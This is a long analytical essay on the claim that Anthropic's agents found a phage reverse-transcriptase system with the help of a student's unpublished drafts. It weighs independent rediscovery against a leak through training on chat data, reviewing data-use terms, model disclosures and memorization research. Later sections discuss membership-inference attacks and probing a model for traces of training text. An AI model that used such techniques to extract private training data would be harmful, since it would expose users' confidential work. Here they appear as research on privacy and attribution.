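DRT10 is a bacterial reverse transcriptase that helps cells resist phages. It copies a short part of an RNA template over and over, much as telomerase does, so the DNA it makes is a row of repeats. ART's repeats are instead already in the phage's genome. A biologist who had read about both DRT10 and TIGR-Tas would be alert to repeats near reverse transcriptases, but would still have to look at the right stretch of DNA to find ART.

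Even without this specialist literature, a model would have encountered the idea that odd repeats deserve attention. Anthropic notes in its announcement that scientists first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeat sequence in the DNA of certain bacteria. That well-known story could explain why an agent would pursue the array once it had noticed it, but not why it looked at that DNA in the first place.

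Stanford researchers may have found a closer precedent. Bot Mutiny cites a TechCrunch report in which Amodei credits them with an earlier system that is "in some ways similar" to ART. Bot Mutiny doesn't name the system or explain the similarity. If the Stanford system also has an array beside a reverse transcriptase, and the team published it before Anthropic finished training Mythos 5, the model could have learned the key association from a public paper. If the two systems have only similar enzymes in common, the paper would have helped much less.

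### What specialists knew informally

Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes and the University of California, San Francisco, told the New York Times, "Many of us know about these systems." Bot Mutiny quotes the remark from The Irish Times's reprint of the story, but without the context that would show which systems he meant. He may have meant the enzymes, which were already in the literature. He would have to have meant the whole arrangement for his remark to show that the array was common knowledge among specialists.

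Mestre had said something similar in September, that people already knew of the system. His statement is more credible because it doesn't help him. The more groups knew about ART, the weaker his claim to priority and the less Anthropic would have needed his drafts.

Zhang's reaction, however, suggests that the system was not common knowledge in the field. He reviewed the paper and called the finding "genuinely intriguing" in a comment that Anthropic included in its announcement. He could have said this about a system he had already heard of, but it would be odd to say about one that everybody in the field knew. Perhaps a few groups knew of the array but most specialists did not.

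Several groups could have known about the array without publishing it. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim*, the biologist Lucas Harrington wrote in a post that spotting an odd group of genes and repeats is often easy, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly later endorsed the post. Researchers who take this view would keep an array to themselves until they could explain it, and Mestre's four years of unpublished work would fit that pattern. The lack of earlier papers is therefore weak evidence that nobody had noticed the array.

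Informal knowledge can reach a model through training only if someone writes it down, for example in a conference abstract, an online poster or a thesis in a university's repository. Bot Mutiny cites no such document that describes the array. Al-Shayeb's Berkeley thesis on very large phages would be a natural place to look, although it could easily omit the repeats beside one enzyme.

The DNA was public, and so was some evidence that the array was active. Constantin reports that the array's RNAs reached 8% of a phage's RNA in measurements that other researchers had already published. Anyone who plotted those measurements along the phage's genome would probably have seen a tall peak where there was no protein gene. Those researchers may have seen the peak and moved on because they were studying something else.

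If many groups knew of the array informally, Mestre's experience would also be less of a coincidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten groups knew of it and that each independently had a 50% chance of having discussed it with Claude. The chance that at least one group had done so would be 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%, so someone in Mestre's position would almost certainly exist whether or not anything had leaked.

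But going by the same numbers, about five groups had described the array to Claude. If Anthropic had trained on conversations like theirs, the array would have had more chances to enter the training data. So informal knowledge of the array makes it less likely that Mestre's drafts in particular were the source, but it doesn't make it less likely that the source was some private conversation.

### What Anthropic's scientists contributed

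Finkelstein pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists to question how much of the work Claude had done. His point also bears on the match with Mestre's work, because experts in the same field tend to look in the same places. But "senior molecular biologist" is a broad description. Someone who had spent years on retrons or CRISPR would know to check for an RNA or an array beside a reverse transcriptase, but a specialist in human cells might not. Bot Mutiny adds only that all six authors list Anthropic as an affiliation.

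The scientists' most important decision before the search run was probably to look for reverse transcriptases. If the brief had asked for new sugar-digesting enzymes, the agents would almost certainly have missed ART. Many reverse transcriptases are unstudied, and those that biologists have studied often have unusual partners. A team with no knowledge of jumbotrons could have chosen these enzymes for those general reasons, just as Mestre did when he chose his own field.

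The scientists could also have influenced the search before anyone wrote the brief. The team that trained Claude in biology also ran the laboratory, so its biologists may have taught the model some of their working habits, such as reading the non-coding DNA on either side of an unfamiliar gene. The agents could then have drawn on a lot of expert guidance without Mestre's files, even if the opening brief was as short as Anthropic says.

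After the search run, the scientists had 19 reports to choose from, and they directed the further analysis. But according to Anthropic's announcement, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, the scientists' "involvement was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". Directing the analysis is neither, so the announcement understates their role unless the sentence refers only to the search run.

This later work can't explain how the array got into the agent's report, because by Constantin's account the agent had counted the repeats before it filed anything. It could explain why ART became the subject of a paper rather than one of the other 18 candidates. Molecular biologists who read 19 reports would be drawn to the one that looked like CRISPR, and Mestre's team may have kept working on the jumbotrons for the same reason. If so, part of the match comes from biologists finding similar things interesting.

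Experts outside the company disagree about how much credit Claude deserves. Recul reports that Gustavo Sudre of King's College London sees a real shift, because people gave the agent a broad direction and it decided for itself which patterns were important. Finkelstein gives more weight to the experts who organized the work. On either view, the scientists and the agent could have reached ART without Mestre's unpublished work.

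### How much a match should raise suspicion

Separate groups have independently made the same discovery about these enzymes. In 2024 two laboratories, Samuel Sternberg's at Columbia University and Zhang's at MIT and the Broad Institute, each reported that an antiviral reverse transcriptase called DRT2 builds a gene that is not in the bacterium's genome. The enzyme repeatedly copies an RNA and joins the copies into one long repetitive gene. The two groups reached this result at about the same time, even though it is much stranger than an array beside an enzyme.

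Mestre's own work also shows that people can find ART without a leak. It is less clear how hard ART was to find. If specialists needed the three years from 2022 to 2025 to notice the array, it is remarkable that an agent noticed it in a 21-hour search, but the specialists may have noticed it in the first week.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why this matters:

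*odds of a leak after seeing the match = odds before × (chance of a match with a leak ÷ chance of a match without one)*

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a 5% chance is odds of 5 to 95. A leak here means that an unpublished description of the array reached the agents by any route. Suppose the agents would report ART 90% of the time after a leak. The match then multiplies the odds of a leak by 3 (90 ÷ 30) if an independent search would find ART 30% of the time, and by 90 if it would find ART only 1% of the time.

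The table applies these two multipliers to three different starting beliefs. All the numbers are invented.

| Belief in a leak before the match | After the match, if an independent search finds ART 30% of the time | After the match, if an independent search finds ART 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 48% |
| 5% | 14% | 83% |
| 20% | 43% | 96% |

Someone who initially puts the chance of a leak at 5% should still think a leak unlikely if the chance of finding ART independently was 30%, but quite likely if that chance was 1%. So two reasonable people could agree on every fact about Mestre's drafts and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how easy ART was to find.

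There is evidence for both a high and a low rate. Harrington's view that odd clusters and repeats are often easy to find suggests a high one, and so does Shipman's remark if he meant the array. Mythos 5's internal signals for repeated DNA also suggest that an agent would usually notice the array once it had opened the DNA sequence. But an agent found ART on what Constantin calls a side path, which a second search with the same brief might never take. One successful run isn't enough to tell whether the chance of finding ART is 30% or 1%.

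Given the literature and the informal knowledge in the field, a rate nearer 30% seems more plausible than 1%, at least for a search that experts had aimed at reverse transcriptases. Nobody has measured the rate, so this is a judgment about a field in which many people look for the same kind of oddity.

The two rates apply to a search for ART in particular. Any of the 19 reports could have matched somebody's unpublished work, so the dispute is less surprising. That doesn't change the calculation about whether Mestre's own description of ART reached the agents.

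### Details that would be harder to explain

Mestre's supporters could reply that the test should be shared unpublished details, not general resemblance. Public knowledge may explain why both groups found an array beside a reverse transcriptase, but it would be a much weaker explanation for why both accounts contained the same unpublished detail.

Anyone can read most of the details from the DNA, so a match on them adds almost nothing to the evidence for a leak. If Mestre's drafts also say that the units are about 200 nucleotides long, that a partner gene sits beside the enzyme and that there are no *cas* genes nearby, they match Anthropic's account because both are correct. A careful independent observer would almost always report the same things.

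A match on an arbitrary choice, such as where the repeat unit begins, would be more informative. A row of repeats has no single correct starting point, so biologists could in principle begin a 200-letter unit at any of 200 positions. It would be suspicious if both accounts began it at the same unusual position, but not if both began it where the array begins or where a common repeat-finding program puts the boundary.

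Shared mistakes are even better evidence, just as identical wrong answers from two students suggest copying. For example, the drafts and the ART report might both assign the partner gene to the wrong protein family, or leave out the same phage for no good reason. The same database or program could have misled both groups, though, so someone would have to rule that out first.

One such detail could outweigh a high rate of independent rediscovery. Suppose an independent team had a 2% chance of making the same odd choice, while a leak would certainly have passed it on. The detail alone would multiply the odds of a leak by 50. Together with the multiplier of 3 from the match itself, it would raise a 5% belief in a leak to about 89%. These numbers are invented too, and a real leak might pass on the general idea without the detail.

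That last possibility limits what a lack of shared details could show. If Mestre's drafts explain what the system does and Anthropic says it doesn't know, that would be some evidence against the agents having learned a whole chapter, but much weaker evidence against the partial guidance that Mestre suspected.

No detail made public so far distinguishes use of Mestre's data from independent discovery. Mestre has not pointed to a shared mistake or an arbitrary choice, and two groups could have independently read everything he has publicly described about the match from the same DNA.

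## Whether Claude was trained on user conversations

Mestre worries that Anthropic trained a later Claude model on conversations he had with an earlier one. Anthropic denies training Claude on user transcripts. This is a dispute about fact, unlike the question of how easy ART was to find, which is partly a matter of judgment. Anthropic's terms state when it may train on a conversation, and its disclosures about individual models give some evidence of whether it has.

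### The rules before August 2025

Mestre regularly used Claude for three years, and for about the first two, Anthropic generally needed consumers' permission to train on their chats. Willison (2024), a software developer's blog, quotes Anthropic as saying in June 2024 that it trained its generative models on user-submitted data only with "explicit permission", and that so far it had not trained them on any such data.

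The second part of that statement was out of date within a year. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic listed "data from Claude users who have opted in" among the training sources for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were trained on web data up to March 2025.

Users could also give Anthropic a conversation without changing any setting. In an older notice about model training, Anthropic listed conversations that users had sent as feedback and conversations it had flagged for safety review. Mestre could have sent feedback by clicking the thumbs-up button under an edit he liked.

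### The August 2025 change

On 28 August 2025 Anthropic changed the terms for its consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max), including Claude Code sessions run from those accounts. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), users could allow or refuse training on their chats and change that choice later in the privacy settings.

Others described the change less neutrally. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025), a note for a project that records changes to online terms, calls it a move from opt-in to opt-out. The law firm Goldfarb told clients in *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that training was now the default and that users who objected had to refuse in a pop-up window or in their settings.

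These descriptions are compatible. Existing users eventually had to make a selection, but those who clicked through the pop-up without changing anything gave permission. Mestre could therefore have agreed to training without remembering it. His demand for explicit consent instead of ambiguous default settings may come from such an experience, or it may just be his general view of consent.

Existing users had until 28 September to decide, according to Goldfarb, but the date in Anthropic's announcement is 8 October, so the company seems to have extended the deadline. After it passed, they could not keep using Claude on a consumer plan without choosing.

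The new terms applied only to new or resumed chats. If Mestre discussed a chapter with Claude in 2024 and never went back to that chat, it stayed under the old rules. If he reopened it in November 2025 with training allowed, the old messages probably became eligible too. Anthropic's help page for consumers, *Is my data used for model training?*, lists "the entire related conversation" among the data the company may use. A dissertation could easily lead to this situation, since a student may return to the same long chat for months.

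Allowing training also extended how long Anthropic kept a user's data, from 30 days to five years. If Mestre allowed it, the company should still have his conversations from the autumn of 2025, unless he deleted them, and could check whether any described the array. Anthropic promises not to use deleted conversations for future training, but that promise doesn't cover models it has already trained.

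### What a consumer's permission covered

The permission mostly does not cover the Slack messages and Google Drive that Mestre had linked to Claude. Anthropic excludes "raw content from connectors" from the data it uses to improve its models, and gives Google Drive as an example. A file would not be eligible for that use merely because Claude had opened it through the connection.

However, if Mestre copied a passage from the file into the chat, the exclusion doesn't cover it, because it became part of the conversation. The exclusion probably doesn't cover Claude's replies either. If Claude summarized a document about the array for him, the summary was not raw content from a connector, and it might have contained the whole idea in a paragraph.

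Chats in incognito mode are also excluded, even when the user has otherwise allowed training.

The two older exceptions remain. When a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it, even if the user has refused training in their settings.

A thesis about viruses could also plausibly trip a safety filter for dangerous biology, although phages infect only bacteria. According to the help page, Anthropic uses flagged chats mainly to improve enforcement of its rules, including by training models for its safeguards team. A draft used this way might have trained a filter rather than Claude. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, the exception is broader, and the privacy policy in force since 12 January 2026 lets Anthropic train on flagged conversations whatever the user's setting, without limiting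 that training to safety models.

Before training, Anthropic filters or obscures sensitive data. According to its consumer page on personal data, it also removes the link between a chat and details that identify the user, such as an email address. Neither step would do much to protect Mestre's unpublished data. A paragraph about 200-letter repeats in a phage contains no personal details, so a privacy filter probably wouldn't remove it. And once Anthropic had cut the link to his account, it would have to search the training data for the content rather than for his name.

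Anthropic changed its rules again on 9 June 2026, requiring prompts and outputs from Mythos-class models to be kept for 30 days on every platform for safety work. The change affected businesses that had arranged for the company to keep nothing, but not consumer plans. According to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, the company said it would not train on the retained data. The rule could hardly have affected ART, because it took effect on the day Anthropic released Mythos 5.

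### University and other commercial accounts

If Mestre's account was commercial, his drafts had much stronger protection. The August 2025 change did not apply to Claude for Work, Claude for Education or access through Anthropic's programming interface. For commercial products, Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* rules out training on chats and coding sessions unless the customer joins the Development Partner Program, which involves sharing Claude Code sessions, or explicitly opts in some other way. Feedback is another exception, so a thumbs-up could make material from a university account available for training.

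Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, when the company handles text on behalf of a commercial customer, that customer is the controller, meaning it decides how the data may be used. Under a university contract, the controller would be the University of Copenhagen.

But someone who works at a university may still use a personal account. Anthropic's *Claude for Life Science Teams* offers scientists the consumer Pro and Max plans as well as the commercial Team and Enterprise plans. A doctoral student who pays for Pro to edit a thesis is a consumer, even if the laboratory reimburses the subscription. Another student in the same laboratory could be using the same model through a Team plan, under different rules. Reports that Mestre's account was "private" fit Pro or Max somewhat better, but they aren't conclusive.

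### What Anthropic has disclosed about its models

The best public evidence of what Anthropic did with the data it was allowed to use is what it has disclosed about particular models.

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they trained and tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, describes the training data as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. It does not list data from users, although the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did.

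The Mythos 5 list doesn't mention user data, but this is only weak evidence for the denial, because the list is also less detailed than the older one in other ways. The older list named paid contractors and data-labelling services. The new one doesn't, yet immediately after it Anthropic explains that it hires workers through data platforms, who help improve its models partly by choosing between answers. Either the list is incomplete, or "private datasets" is broad enough to include what those workers produce. In both cases, Anthropic could still have trained on user data without naming it in the list.

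European law requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the template requires them to disclose whether they trained the model on data from user interactions.

In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released on 23 July 2026, Anthropic said it had used user conversations and data from its other services for training. It explained that it may train on chats and coding sessions when users send feedback or otherwise allow it, within its terms and the law.

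Two months before Anthropic announced ART, it stated in a legally required document that it had trained Claude Opus 5 on user interactions. Mythos 5, the model that found ART, had come out about six weeks before Opus 5, and the same consumer terms were in force while Anthropic prepared both. Anthropic could have used conversations to train one model and not the other, but the terms contain no obvious reason for doing so.

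The summary gives little idea of how much user data Anthropic used. Anthropic did not give the share of the training text that came from users, so a "yes" could mean millions of conversations or a small set that people had sent in with a thumbs-down. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, grades these summaries, and its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) criticizes this one for not naming the services from which Anthropic collected user data.

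Mythos 5 also has a summary, which AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists with the same grades as Opus 5's, a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The summary's answer about user interactions bears on Mestre's case far more directly than the Opus 5 answer. If the answer is no, it would strongly support the denial, since it would be a formal statement about the right model. If it is yes, either the denial was wrong when taken literally or the company meant something narrower.

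Anthropic made further legal disclosures in the prospectus for its share offering, filed on 26 October. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reproduces passages from the prospectus on copyright. In them, the company says that courts have not settled how some copyright doctrines apply to AI training, and defends its position as one held in good faith. That defence is relevant to authors whose published work Anthropic used without asking, but it has little to do with a thesis draft, where the dispute is over whether the author agreed to the use.

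### What the denial could mean

Anthropic listed data from consenting users as a training source for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and said it also used user data to train Opus 5. These disclosures don't fit the broadest reading of the denial, that Anthropic has never trained any Claude model on users' conversations.

It is more natural to read "Claude" as meaning Mythos 5, because the question was about the model that found ART and a spokesperson could easily call that model by the family name. The system card supports this reading only weakly. If this is what Anthropic meant and the statement is true, Mestre's drafts could not have reached the agents through ordinary training on his chats, whatever kind of account he had.

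Anthropic could also have meant that it doesn't train on conversations without permission. Companies often shorten such a policy to "we don't train on your data", and a press office answering quickly might do the same. This reading fits every document, including the "yes" for Opus 5. But it makes the answer to Mestre depend on a setting in his account, because he may have given permission in the pop-up. The difference between this reading and the one about Mythos 5 matters most, because under that one the answer is no.

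The denial might instead cover only the part of training that taught Claude biology, though that is a strained reading of a statement about how Anthropic trained "Claude". The team that ran the laboratory also did the biology training. Anthropic formed that team in the spring of 2026, and its members may have known exactly what was in their own teaching material but little about the general training data. The sentence about transcripts also came just before one about the molecular biology team. The documents are consistent with this reading, but only because they contain so little about biology training.

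The word "transcripts" allows another narrow reading. A company could train on material derived from conversations, such as users' requests without Claude's replies, new exercises a model wrote to resemble them, or only a record of which answers people preferred. An employee might truthfully say that none of these is a transcript.

Anthropic has tools that could do part of this. In one that it describes, Anthropic Insights, Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers fixed questions about each, such as what task the user is working on. The tool then groups similar answers. Anthropic uses it to study how people use Claude, and there is no sign that it trains models on the output. But if Claude summarized one of Mestre's tasks as "analysing repeats beside a reverse transcriptase in jumbo phages", even that short phrase would contain the association that ART depends on.

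Anthropic used similar wording in its summary for Opus 5, where it wrote that it may include "data derived from" its employees' use of internal models. That makes it a little more plausible that "transcripts" was a deliberate choice, but people also use the word loosely for anything typed into a chatbot. Anthropic's list for Mythos 5 includes synthetic data from other models, which could in principle contain traces of what those models had learned from users, though nothing in the list suggests that it did.

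The denial may not cover data from employees. If a biologist at Anthropic discussed odd arrays with an internal version of Claude, the company could have trained a later model on that discussion without using any customer's transcript. But this could explain the match with Mestre's work only if the biologist already knew about the array.

The exact wording of the denial is weak evidence. In Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish version, Anthropic denies training Claude on "users' input", which would include requests without replies. But the next clause refers to "such records", which sounds more like transcripts, and either term could be a translator's choice.

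Anthropic doesn't appear to have publicly explained which of these it meant. It could do so in one sentence, for example by stating that the training data for Mythos 5 contained no consumer conversations and nothing derived from them. Until it does, the most likely readings are that the company was talking about Mythos 5 or restating its policy on permission. The first is closer to the words it used, though the second fits better with what it disclosed about Opus 5.

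### A worked example: drafts from 2025 and 2026

The rules are easier to apply to particular dates. Suppose that Mestre uploaded drafts in February 2025, November 2025 and February 2026. The November date is useful because it falls after both the change in consumer terms and the latest date by which his team says it knew about the repeats.

Training could have been the route only if the draft also arrived before Anthropic finished collecting data for Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the cutoff for Fable 5 is January 2026. The same date applies to Mythos 5 because the two models have the same weights.

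The table shows whether the rules allowed Anthropic to train Claude on the draft in each case. The answers apply if he typed or uploaded the text directly, no safety filter flagged the chat, and he gave feedback only where the table mentions it.

| Account and setting | February 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer, training refused or never allowed | No | No | No |
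| Consumer, training allowed | Only if he had already opted in, or reopened the chat later under the new terms | Yes | Yes |
| Consumer, training refused, but feedback sent on the chat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commercial or university, no feedback or opt-in | No | No | No |
| Commercial or university, with feedback or opt-in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Before the January 2026 cutoff? | Yes | Yes | No |

The February 2025 draft was shared early enough to be used in training, but if Mestre used a consumer account, the rules mostly kept it out. For Claude to be trained on it, he would have had to opt in when few people had a reason to, send feedback, or return to the chat months later. The draft also might not have described the array, since he has not said publicly whether his team knew about the repeats that early.

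The team knew about the array when the February 2026 draft was written, and a consumer account with training allowed gave Anthropic permission to train on the draft. But the draft came a few weeks after the published training cutoff.

That cutoff may not be exact. In the summary for Opus 5, Anthropic said it had collected some of the data up to July 2026, the month it released the model. A single published date probably describes how recent a model's general knowledge is, and the company may keep adding smaller sets of data, such as feedback and exercises, until shortly before release. If it did this with Mythos 5, which came out in June, a conversation from February could still have been early enough to include, though this is less likely than for one from the previous autumn.

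The November 2025 draft should worry Mestre most. It could have described the array, and Claude received it about two months before the training cutoff. On a consumer account, one click in a pop-up would have made it eligible for training. Conversations became eligible at the end of August for users who accepted the new terms on the first day, and in early October for those who waited until the deadline. The cutoff was around January, so the conversations that matter most come from roughly three to five months of his three years with Claude.

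A "yes" in the table means only that Anthropic could have trained on the draft. The company didn't promise to use every eligible conversation, and for Opus 5 it says that chats "may be used". It might have preferred coding sessions, taken a small sample, or dropped long documents. For Mythos 5 it also removed duplicates and filtered the data. So if Mestre had allowed training in November 2025, his suspicion would be more plausible, but the draft might still never have entered a training set.

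A "no" is stronger evidence, but it shows only that Anthropic promised not to train on the conversations. Anthropic could have broken its own rules by accident, for instance if software misread a privacy setting. There is no sign that this happened. Anthropic also has strong reasons to prevent it, since its many business customers pay partly for the assurance that it won't train on their work.

Besides searching his old chats, Mestre can check whether he paid for a consumer plan. His current privacy setting is less useful because he may have changed it since November 2025, for example after reading about ART. Only an older record would show what it was then.

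## Whether a few conversations could teach a model the finding

Even if Mestre allowed training in November 2025 and one of his chats about the array went into the training data for Mythos 5, that alone would not explain how the agents found ART. The passage about the array would also have to survive data cleaning, and the model would have to retain something from it that changed how an agent treated a stretch of raw DNA.

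### From a chat to an agent's attention

The finding contains no personal details, so cleaning the data would probably not remove it. Removing duplicates could matter more. A student who edits a chapter with Claude may paste in nearly the same text many times, and a program that drops near-copies might keep only one. The finding would remain in the data, but without most of the repetition that would have helped the model learn it.

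What a model learns from a chat also depends on how the company uses it. A developer can train a model to predict every word of a conversation or only the assistant's replies. Either would expose the model to the finding, because when Claude rewrites a paragraph about the array, its reply contains the finding. But a developer can also use chats mainly to learn which answers people prefer. A model trained on thousands of thumbs-up clicks could learn to write clearer paragraphs without learning much about phages.

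A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, so Mythos 5 could not have forgotten anything between the end of its training and the search. The gap of several months between the draft and the search therefore matters less than it might seem. Forgetting happens during training, because each new batch of text adjusts the same weights. If the model was trained on Mestre's chat early on, the large amount of text that followed could have weakened whatever it had learned.

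The model would also have to apply a finding it learned in English to DNA. The draft would describe in words a long array beside certain enzymes, while the agent was looking at rows of the letters A, C, G and T. But the agent knew it was examining a reverse transcriptase, and if it also knew that the DNA came from a jumbo phage, those two facts could have been enough for it to recall the association.

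### What makes a model retain a text

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured how often models reproduce their training text word for word. This happens more often when the model is larger, when the text occurred more often in training, and when the prompt contains more of the surrounding text. All three effects are logarithmic, so going from one copy of a text to ten makes about as much difference as going from ten to a hundred.

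But a model can retain something from a text that it can't quote. It can also produce a text it has never seen, just as it can answer a sum that was not in its training data. To deal with both problems, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, defined memorization through compression. The more probable a model finds a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode the text with that model's help. They compare the model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language:

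*memorized bits = bits needed with the reference model alone − bits needed with both models*

The subtraction removes whatever a good model could have predicted anyway.

They first trained small models on random sequences, which contain no patterns, so a model could improve only by memorizing them. As they added data, the total amount a model memorized rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (adjustable number). They then switched to web text, carefully removing duplicates. Larger models memorized more of each text, but all models memorized less of each as the training set grew. Once a model reached its memory limit, it began to learn patterns that many texts shared instead of the details of particular ones.

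Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or roughly 0.002 bits per training token if it divided its capacity equally. A chapter of 10,000 tokens would get about 19 bits, less than three typed characters take up. The figure for Mythos 5 could be quite different, and no real model divides its capacity equally. But a large model probably stores very little of an ordinary document that it sees once.

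Training on a text twice instead of once can make it clearly easier to detect that a model trained on it. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 44 million parameters, one once on a full dataset and the other twice on half of it. They then tried to tell which texts each model had trained on. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.620 for the model trained once on each text and 0.744 for the model trained twice.

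They also found that texts seen later in training tend to be easier to detect, although the length of the text complicates this. That could matter for Mestre because developers usually teach a model to hold a conversation near the end of training, which is a natural time to use real chats. A chat used then would be followed by less text that could weaken its trace in the model than a web page used at the start.

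### Quoting a draft, knowing the finding, or leaning towards it

Mythos 5 could have retained enough of a draft to quote it, enough to state the finding, or only enough to be slightly more likely to examine repeats. These require very different amounts of information.

Quoting takes by far the most information. If a draft included the DNA sequence of one 200-letter repeat unit, quoting it would take about 400 bits, since each letter is one of four and so takes two bits. That is about twenty times the chapter's equal share in the example above.

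Learning the finding takes much less than memorizing the thesis's wording. Mythos 5 had surely learned from public text what jumbo phages, reverse transcriptases and repeat arrays are, so it would only have to learn the connection between them. It could then answer a question about what is beside the enzyme without being able to repeat a sentence of the thesis.

A model might need even less information to lean slightly toward the finding. The agents scored 3,564 candidate partner families, and singling out one of them takes about 12 bits, because 12 yes-or-no answers can distinguish 4,096 options. A vaguer inclination, such as to look at repeats near phage enzymes, might take only a few bits. These are theoretical minimums, and real models store information less efficiently. But because the minimums are so small, a chapter that left almost nothing in the model could still have had some influence.

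A leaning in the model could also have affected the search, because the agents had to judge for themselves what was interesting. According to Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), a Turkish newspaper's version of Mestre's October interview with Anadolu Ajansı, the agents were told to find "new and interesting" reverse transcriptases. Recul reports that the agent that found ART called the DNA beside the gene "spectacular".

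That enthusiasm isn't evidence that Mestre's drafts influenced the model, however, because the public story of CRISPR would already have strongly inclined any model towards repeats. The drafts would have had more effect on which enzymes an agent chose to examine.

Morris and colleagues also have direct evidence that a model can retain traces of a text it can't reproduce. In some of their experiments, they could identify training texts very reliably, with a score of 0.97, but couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them.

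### A handful of drafts on a subject with little else written

The novelty of Mestre's finding would have helped a model retain it. The model could not have predicted the finding from other text, and training adjusts the weights more when a prediction is badly wrong.

The finding may also have come up many times. According to Bot Mutiny, the New York Times reported that the whole team regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts. The array could have appeared in several people's accounts, as a comment in a script, a figure caption or part of an abstract. Mestre also used Claude for scientific analysis, so Claude may have explained the array to him in its own words. Varied wording tends to help a model learn a fact rather than memorize a sentence, and paraphrases are more likely than exact copies to get past a program that removes duplicates.

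But ten separate chats with one mention each of the array would probably teach a model more than one chat with ten mentions. If the same paragraph appears ten times in a chat, a model in training can predict the last nine copies largely by copying the first. It makes few errors on them, so they barely change its weights.

A model would also be less likely to retain the finding about jumbo phages because there was no other public writing about it. A fact about CRISPR appears in thousands of documents, and each one reinforces it. Without that reinforcement, later training could have gradually erased the finding. The model might also have lost the one new detail even if it retained the rest. A chapter about a reverse transcriptase with a partner protein and an RNA looks a lot like the published work on retrons, so a model could absorb it as one more example of that pattern.

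The chats that could have described the array before the training cutoff came from a few months at most, and even a team that chatted a lot would have produced a tiny share of the training data.

Mythos 5 therefore probably could not quote Mestre's drafts. It could have learned the finding as a fact if the array came up in several separate chats, especially if Anthropic used them late in training or more than once. If Anthropic used only one or two chats, it seems more likely that the model learned a faint leaning toward the finding or nothing at all. Any percentage would be falsely precise because the odds depend on how many of the team's chats Anthropic used, how often and at what stage, and none of that is public.

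### Looking for traces of a particular text

Membership inference means testing whether a particular text was in a model's training data. A model usually assigns a higher probability to a text if it has trained on it, so the simplest method counts every text above a chosen probability as training data. This method makes many mistakes because models also assign high probabilities to plain, conventional writing.

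A stronger method accounts for how predictable each text is. The tester trains many reference models, some with the text in their training data and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. Hayes and colleagues tried this on an unusually large scale, training more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and using 128 reference models for each attack in their main experiments.

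When they trained the target models in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the test's scores ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. The score is the chance that the test ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. For the largest model, that chance was only about 55% (0.553). Larger models weren't consistently harder or easier to test, so extrapolating to a model the size of Mythos 5 is risky.

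Morris and colleagues did extrapolate, using only the simple cutoff method. They derived a formula that predicts success from the size of the model and the amount of training data, then tested it on larger models. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on about 19 million short texts, the formula predicted a score of 0.95 and they measured 0.96. With about 171 million texts, it predicted 0.55 and they measured just under 0.55. A score of 0.5 on their measure also means guessing. Modern models train on so much text for their size that the formula predicts a score no better than guessing.

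These results are averages for typical texts. A thesis chapter with rare terms and a surprising finding might stand out more, so they don't prove that a test on it would fail. But they do mean that a positive result for one chapter deserves little trust unless the test's false alarm rate on similar chapters is known.

That error rate is very hard to determine. The tester would need to know how Mythos 5 would have scored the chapter if it had never trained on it, and no such version of Mythos 5 is available. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) cites a paper by Zhang, Das and colleagues titled *Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data* (2024).

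Mythos 5 can't have trained on chapters Mestre wrote after its data was collected, so he might try using them for comparison. But later chapters also differ in other ways, and may be more polished or cover different results. Hayes and colleagues explain that this mistake undermined several earlier studies, which reported high success partly because their training texts were older than their comparison texts.

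Anthropic doesn't need membership inference at all, because it can search its training data for the drafts.

### Asking the model what it knows

A more informative test would be to ask Mythos 5 about things that only a reader of the drafts should know. Outsiders can ask Fable 5, which has the same weights. They would have to turn off web search and avoid Mestre's own account, where Claude could look up the answers in his files. They would also have to avoid models trained on text from after September 2026, because those models could have learned the nickname "jumbotrons" from newspapers that have since printed it.

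A tester could start with the nickname, but how easily a model can guess depends on which way the question is asked. A model asked what a "jumbotron" is in phage biology could guess that the word combines "jumbo phage" and "retron" and give a nearly correct answer without having seen the word. The tester should also ask about an invented word such as "gigatron". If the model explains both equally well, it is guessing. It would be much harder to guess the nickname from a description of the enzyme.

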